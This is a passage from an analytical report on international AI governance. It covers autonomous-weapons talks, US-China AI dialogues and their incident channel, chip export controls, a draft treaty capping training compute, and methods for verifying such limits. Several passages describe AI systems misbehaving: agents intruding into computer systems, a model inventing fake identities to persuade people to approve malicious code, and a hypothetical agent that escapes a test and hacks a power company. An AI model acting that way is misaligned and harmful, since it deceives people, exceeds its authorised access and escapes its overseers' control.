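Nuclear command is even more secret, and a government that let foreigners inspect it might show them how to disable it. For now, a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control depends on each government's own fear of an accidental war. That fear is a real incentive to keep the promise, but it cannot reassure a rival that suspects the promise is being broken.

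Some rules would be easier to check than others. Examining captured weapons could help verify a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since software trained to recognise human figures has few legitimate uses in an unmanned bomb. Breaches of limits on where a weapon may operate would leave some evidence on the ground. A general duty to keep "meaningful human control" would be the hardest to check, because breaches would leave almost no evidence.

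### The landmine route

Frustration with the same convention led to the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. More than 160 eventually joined.

The United States, Russia, China and India did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade almost ended. The treaty also changed the behaviour of some outsiders, including the United States, which largely stopped using the mines for many years. But it did not stop Russia from laying huge numbers of them in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

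Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could follow the same route or negotiate through the General Assembly, where they have enough votes. They would have enough willing participants to start. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

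The comparison with landmines is less encouraging about whether a treaty would change the behaviour of states outside it. Landmines killed and maimed civilians for decades after wars ended, and many generals thought they could manage without them. Autonomous weapons have no comparable public record of victims, and their military value is rising. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out many of the most important developers. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that such a treaty would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated, a worry that Poland or South Korea could share.

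Negotiating a protocol within the CCW in Geneva does not guarantee that the major powers will join it either. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can use the consensus rule to weaken the text and then decline to ratify. The protocol on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995 before any army had used such weapons, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention itself.

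A narrow treaty against autonomous weapons that target people would have the best chance of repeating what the landmine ban achieved. A mine is a crude automatic weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a child, and armies that accepted this argument against mines might accept it against autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would not cover autonomous attacks on tanks or ships, or AI in nuclear command. The experts in Geneva could continue to discuss attacks on tanks and ships while willing states negotiated the ban elsewhere.

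## The direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China negotiate alongside 126 other parties at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. They have also discussed AI directly, first in 2024 and again in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. The direct talks have so far produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, and an understanding on military AI that only the United States has described.

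### From Geneva to Lima

Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and neither side announced an agreement.

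The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, whose senior officials worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with support from agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

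A government that values talks mainly as a sign of good relations may cancel them when relations worsen. China did so in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The AI talks also lapsed, though nobody announced their end. China's account of an August 2024 meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, indicated that there would be a second round, but it never took place under President Biden (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

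During that gap, Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and still agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, which confirms that both made the commitment.

The Lima promise, however, covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning systems and computer advice that might lead a president to that decision. It has no means of verification, and it probably required neither side to change its plans, since neither was known to be preparing to let a machine launch its missiles.

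### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) noted. US Treasury Secretary Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to one, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

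By then, the talks on AI had moved to different officials. Bessent handled the preparations for Xi's visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during their trade consultations. One advantage of this arrangement is that trade negotiators meet often and have things to offer each other. A drawback is that the people negotiating about AI safety spend most of their time on tariffs.

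Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published a list of results, and the passages on AI are almost identical. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese list is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

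| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
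| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). The Chinese list, published within hours, uses "AI" throughout. The American term now means AI in general, and the difference in wording hardly matters as long as everyone remembers that. But an official who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense might think that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count.

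Neither passage on AI limits what either country may build, and neither mentions surveillance or human rights. China's general terms for the relationship make these last two subjects awkward to raise. Wang Yi said that the "respect" the two countries owe each other includes respect for each one's choice of social system, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang added that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, but neither list includes that promise.

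AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta.

### What nobody has defined

According to Bessent, the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

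Incidents from 2026 show how hard it would be to draw that line. The OpenAI agents' intrusions at Hugging Face and in an Australian government database are examples. In another, according to ChinaTechNews, an Anthropic model created fake identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. None of these incidents is known to have affected a Chinese computer, so a narrow definition would not have required Washington to call Beijing about any of them.

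A broader definition would give earlier warning, but every American call would reveal something about what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. China would have the same reason to say little about its own laboratories. The conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore applies even to a phone line, though much less than to inspections.

It is also unclear what makes a model a country's own. Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3. If a gang in a third country removed its safeguards and used it to attack American hospitals, the Chinese government might not know about the attack and could reasonably say it had nothing to report.

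The American and Chinese governments can warn each other only about accidents they know of. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under Chinese rules that took effect that November, many companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within about four hours. Beijing may therefore learn of an accident at a Chinese company sooner than Washington would learn of one at an American company, but that doesn't make Beijing more likely to share the news.

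In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments would discuss an accident involving a military AI system through the AI channel, through military channels or through both.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

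On 10 November, before the third meeting, Bessent told a New York audience that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also covered the speech.

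Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
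- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent's first version would cover a drone choosing a single lorry to attack. The third would cover only the start of a large operation, after which every weapon in it could be autonomous. It would also be easy to satisfy, since even in a heavily automated army a commander would normally give the order to begin. Bessent probably meant the narrower reading, since his last two versions are similar. That reading also fits better with American policy, because two weeks earlier the United States had submitted a paper opposing a binding text on autonomous weapons.

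China has not confirmed any of the three. In its account of the meeting, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin released that day doesn't confirm them either, since its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear risks (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

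No signed text on military AI appears to exist. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. According to Reuters, Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

Bessent may still be right. China confirmed his account of the AI dialogue in May, though only after several days, and Xi could easily have agreed in conversation with a principle so close to his own phrase about human control. But unlike the Lima promise, which appeared in both governments' accounts, this one appears only in an American official's interview, so other governments would be unwise to rely on it yet.

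The dialogue's November session, the only part of the September agreement with a deadline, is also unconfirmed. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may be counting the conversation in Shenzhen as the session.

### Competition over chips

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

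The United States tries to stay ahead mainly through export controls on chips. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and successive governments have adjusted the limit several times. Trump loosened it in December 2025 by deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

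China has not bought many of the chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's drive to build its own chips, and said China was probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but Chinese policy does seem to be part of the reason. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, one designed for the Chinese market. Orders that go to Chinese chipmakers instead give them money and experience.

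Chinese AI companies could also get around the controls, which were designed to restrict where the chips went. A company in Beijing could rent computing power from a data centre in another Asian country and train a model there without any restricted chip entering China.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

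How much the rule will hurt depends on how heavily Chinese companies relied on rented computing power. If they relied on it a lot, the low number of H200 orders is poor evidence that China no longer needs American chips, because its companies were using them abroad.

### Whether the controls help or hinder an agreement

Some Americans see the export controls on chips as something to bargain with. If China wants chips and the United States can withhold them, Washington could offer to sell more in return for limits on dangerous models. The controls might also help indirectly, because a country with a longer lead can slow down without falling behind.

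The tariff dispute of 2025 is the best evidence that governments will trade concessions on export controls. That September the United States extended its Entity List, a trade blacklist, to companies majority-owned by those already on it. In October China tightened its export controls on rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, each government suspended its new measure for a year. The dispute also showed that China has leverage of its own.

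No comparable offer on AI safety has become public. Bessent described Trump's position on chips as a "very firm line" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. An administration that values chip controls because they preserve that lead can't easily trade them for a safety agreement. Members of both parties in Congress have also pressed for tighter controls, which may narrow Trump's room to bargain.

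The opposing argument is that controls convince China that American talk of safety is a cover for holding it back. Reactions to Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down support this. ChinaTechNews reported that Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings fearmongering intended to give the United States an advantage. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Amodei had argued both for cooperating with China and for preventing it from becoming the dominant AI power, which gave both sides some basis for their claims.

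The two leaders are still talking despite the distrust over chips. A few days after the Commerce Department announced its new rule, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi then asked for more coordination on AI safety. The talks that China is known to have suspended in 2024 were about nuclear weapons, and it suspended them over Taiwan.

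The export controls probably do more damage to agreements that would need inspections. To check a limit on AI development, American inspectors might have to learn how many chips a Chinese company has and where it rents the rest. The US government uses the same information to decide which supplies to cut off, so a Chinese official would have good reason to refuse inspections, even if the Americans were sincere about safety. Companies that fear losing their rented computing power also have reason to hide it behind intermediaries, which makes it harder to count.

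Gan's model of a pause points to a similar problem, because the American advantage in chips makes cheating easier to deter but also makes China less willing to sign. Washington therefore has leverage, but it would have to be willing to trade that advantage away to get an agreement.

Analysts disagree about how much the dialogue should try to achieve in the meantime. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft. Brookings thinks both want more than the next phase can deliver. That seems right for now, since the two governments haven't yet said what counts as an incident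 and are some way from agreeing on red lines.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared that AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial dialogues took place while the governments weren't meeting. These dialogues bring together academics, retired officials and company experts, who can discuss ideas without committing their governments to them. Participants often brief officials afterwards, though rarely in public.

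Tsinghua University has run one of the longest series of talks with American partners, including Brookings. In the 13th round, participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control". They also acted out two scenarios, one about non-state actors that threaten national security and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. Another discussion covered AI and nuclear weapons, which the organisers linked to what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima (Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*).

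Scientists have met separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including bans on systems copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

Few of these meetings leave a document that outsiders can check against later events. One exception was a dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the dialogue's written consensus, in which the two delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone. They also described high-level negotiations with experts as a possible way forward on disputes such as rare earths and the Entity List. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the dialogue's last day, so the dialogue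 can't have caused the truce that followed.

It is hard to show that unofficial talks led to the incident channel. Chinese experts were recommending something like it before the September summit. aisafetychina quoted a Tsinghua scholar who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, including joint exercises, shared terms and communication about AI incidents. The governments have now adopted the last of these in principle. They may have taken the idea from the experts or from the 1963 nuclear hotline, which is a more obvious model.

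### What the channel could do in a crisis

The Tsinghua scholar also warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy similarly warns that a distrustful government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for escalation. An incident channel would be most useful in such cases.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators trace it to the United States and, knowing nothing else, put the chance of a deliberate attack at 50 percent. Assume also that Washington would report a real accident 80 percent of the time. If it had ordered the attack, it would make the same call 20 percent of the time, as a cover story. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the chance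 of an attack after a call as

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The call has reduced Beijing's suspicion from 50 to 20 percent. But if Beijing thinks an attacker would make the false call 60 percent of the time, its suspicion falls only to 43 percent.

Once a channel exists, each side can also draw conclusions from the other's silence. With the first set of numbers, the chance of an attack rises to 80 percent if nobody calls. This could be dangerous if Washington is silent only because the company hasn't yet reported the escape. A channel might make a crisis worse if both sides expect it to work but one of them can't provide timely news.

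The figures are invented, but they suggest what the two governments should work on. A warning is more believable when it includes something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the agent's account names, a record of its actions or a working way to shut it down. The people on the line therefore need technical knowledge, practice and permission to share details that may embarrass a company.

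A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that existing hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have tended to treat contact in a crisis as something the other side must earn through better behaviour, whereas American officials want it most when relations are at their worst. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

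Even a well-run channel could not restrain much. It would let one government explain an accident to the other, but it wouldn't prevent the accident or slow the development of the model that caused it. A government that had ordered an attack could lie or stay silent. Neither side has agreed to let the other check a warning, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Other countries may get no warning. Australia suffered one of the worst known incidents of 2026, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would help it only if one of them passed the warning on.

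The agreement is easy to keep because either government would gain little by ignoring the channel. Both sides also gave up almost nothing to make it. China gained recognition as an equal in AI, and Trump could show voters worried about AI that he was doing something without placing new limits on American companies.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will take some of their attention, because they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On AI, they could make progress without new negotiations by publishing a definition of an incident and naming the offices that will respond. China could also include the understanding on military AI in its own account of the meeting, as it did with the nuclear promise in Lima.

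## Proposals for verified limits on AI development

No agreement between Trump and Xi limits how powerful an AI model either country may build. Researchers outside government have described possible limits in detail, including how many chips a company could own without declaring them.

### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the bodies that AI might need into four models. Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper.

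| Model | Task | Older example | Nearest thing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN's scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | China's WAICO, in part |
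| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers compute and access to models | CERN | The network of government AI institutes, in part |

Three of the four proposed organisations have at least a partial counterpart today, probably because they would ask governments only to share knowledge or technology. The fourth, which could hold states to safety rules, has no counterpart.

Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could check governments before it checks companies. States already turn away flights from countries that fail international aviation standards, and they could similarly refuse AI products from countries without a certified regulator. Checking regulators first would expose few company secrets, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator.

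Limits on the two leading powers would need closer checks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a full treaty text, with parts borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much more detailed draft followed in November 2025.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligence. They don't think companies are on track to make it safe, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, possibly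 decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ further operations on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

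The prohibition would start slightly below the level of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

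A company that wanted to train in the middle band would have to submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only methods from an approved list. It would also need written permission from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. The French company Mistral would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a model much weaker than those it already sells.

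The chip rules are just as strict. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. States would have 120 days to find and register these groups, which looks unrealistic because an appendix to the draft allows two years for finding the smallest ones. They would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

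Finally, the treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and of methods for training a model across many small sites. The limits on chip design would affect companies well beyond AI laboratories. Nvidia could keep selling chips to monitored data centres but could not freely improve its designs. Huawei, which is behind Nvidia and trying to catch up, would face the same restriction.

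### What the thresholds mean

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed of each. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about 18 days to complete 10²² operations.

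| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, such as 7.3 days for 16 chips to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, because they assume a less precise number format that lets each chip do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. On either assumption, someone with 16 undeclared chips could exceed the lower threshold undetected but would need years to reach the upper one.

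A thousand hidden chips would be much more serious because they could complete a prohibited training run in about a month, the same time in which the IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium. With 10,000 chips, the run would finish before a typical inspection team arrived.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds above which training becomes illegal, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁷, a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the threshold, so inspectors could concentrate on a few very large data centres. But a threshold that high would also let companies build models far stronger than the ones Scher and colleagues want to stop.

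### How inspectors could check declared chips

Much of the design work on verification systems was already public when Amodei asked the Security Council for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared chips do what their owners claim and that nobody has undeclared chips. It recommends several independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others.

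| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who bought which chips | Partial records exist |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, if states allow access |
| Security features inside chips | What work a chip has done | Some on sale; new ones would take years |
| Devices on network cables or power supplies | Whether data traffic and electricity use fit the declared work | Designs and laboratory tests |
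| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the owner's records are true | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Much the same, without the other state's help | In use |

Cameras are the simplest of these. Data centres already have them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that foreign inspectors would want to install their own, pointed at the chips, to make sure that nobody removed, added or altered any.

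Monitoring features built into chips would reveal the most but be the hardest to trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A Chinese inspector could therefore never be sure that a monitoring feature designed by Nvidia did nothing else, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about one designed by Huawei. New features would also take several years to reach enough chips to matter.

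Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because they can be simple enough for both sides to examine or even build together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think a serious effort could produce some within months. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) set out a design for recording all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, with the aim of telling whether a chip is doing the work its owner has declared. Measuring 100,000 chips in a working data centre would be much harder than measuring one on a laboratory bench.

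Re-running samples would work roughly as follows:

1. While a model trains, the owner's system produces a short code from each piece of the record. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
2. The owner hands these codes to the inspectors.
3. The inspectors pick pieces at random, and the owner sends the full data for those pieces, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and guard together.
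4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then repeat the calculations.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the results agree and whether the work was legal.

Testing a modest sample can be enough to find false pieces. If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and inspectors test *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one piece in 100 is false, 300 tests give a 95 percent chance. If one in 1,000 is false, 300 tests give only a 26 percent chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. The formula assumes that every test of a false piece exposes it, which is optimistic because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work.

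This method can't find work that the owner never recorded. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors account for the material at a plant. Measurement errors would limit this check, as they do in nuclear inspections. A site with 100,000 chips can do about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors could measure its output only to within 1 percent, up to 10²⁴ operations could go unexplained, enough for a prohibited run.

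### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on governments paying for the work and opening their buildings. They are more pessimistic on other points, assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that companies learn to train models across many sites.

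Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that until much more research is done, states could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers. This is compatible with Harack and colleagues' estimate that some devices could be built in months, because building a device is quicker than convincing a rival that nobody can fool it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were still at the research stage.

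For the years in between, Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors in the data centres and requiring owners to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors couldn't identify. Compliance could be checked right away, but few governments would accept such a rule while so many businesses use AI.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Records are less complete for chips outside known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the chips, though it searched just for the largest sites.

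Satellites can usually spot a site that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one public test, a program that classifies satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because they look like ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide larger ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

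A secret site with 10,000 chips could do more than 100 times the prohibited amount of training in a year. It would still need engineers, electricity and a supply of chips, any of which an intelligence service could detect. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for existing chips to fail first as dangerous models come to require less compute.

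### Who would decide and who would enforce

The draft treaty is open to every state, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Taiwan would accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

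China and the United States could also veto inspections. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed unanimously to inspect it. Scher and colleagues borrowed challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead by default, but added this requirement for approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. This would make the treaty weakest against the two states that matter most, although refusing an inspection would look suspicious and each country would still have its own spies and satellites.

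A ruling that either power had broken the treaty would also need that power's agreement. That leaves enforcement to an article on "Protective Actions", which lets any member take proportionate steps to stop a state if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. Sanctions normally come first, but members can go as far as launching cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

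Scher and colleagues in effect side with Baruch's critics, who wanted to keep the veto and leave other states free to respond to a violation. Their approach is more realistic than asking the United States and China to give up their vetoes, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice, then destroy or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines. Countries with only a few data centres might comply, but a great power that had decided to leave would be more likely to ignore this requirement and keep its chips.

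Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and outline stages that could lead up to one. The two powers would first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's essential services. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other before large training runs, and only after that would they agree to limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, and advance notice of training runs would be a natural addition to it.

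### Rewards for accepting controls

States might accept inspections more readily if they got something they want in return. Ho and colleagues suggest offering AI models or compute to states that join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also recommends sharing benefits and limiting trade with outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting a country import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its AI rules.

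The ozone treaty uses the same method, which works only if the members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. For AI, that would require an agreement between the two main suppliers. They currently compete for customers, so a government that disliked one supplier's conditions could turn to the other.

Sharing models can also defeat its own purpose. Ho and colleagues warn that the most useful models may be the most dangerous to spread. A supplier could make misuse easier to stop by keeping the model in its own data centres and giving members remote access. But the supplier could then cut off access at any time, the kind of denial that Pakistan has warned against.

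### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain states' AI development without a treaty. It argues that each great power would disable any rival project that threatened to produce overwhelming AI, because the rival might use the AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Each would expect the others to do this, and so would not start such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

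Sabotage would increase the penalty in the cheating formula. With R = 3, T = 9, P = 1 and d = 0.9, an agreement could survive a detection delay of only 2.7 periods. If sabotage cut P, the cheat's payoff after discovery, from 1 to −9, the agreement could survive a delay of about 10.4 periods. The threat of sabotage works only if the cheat believes the other side would carry it out.

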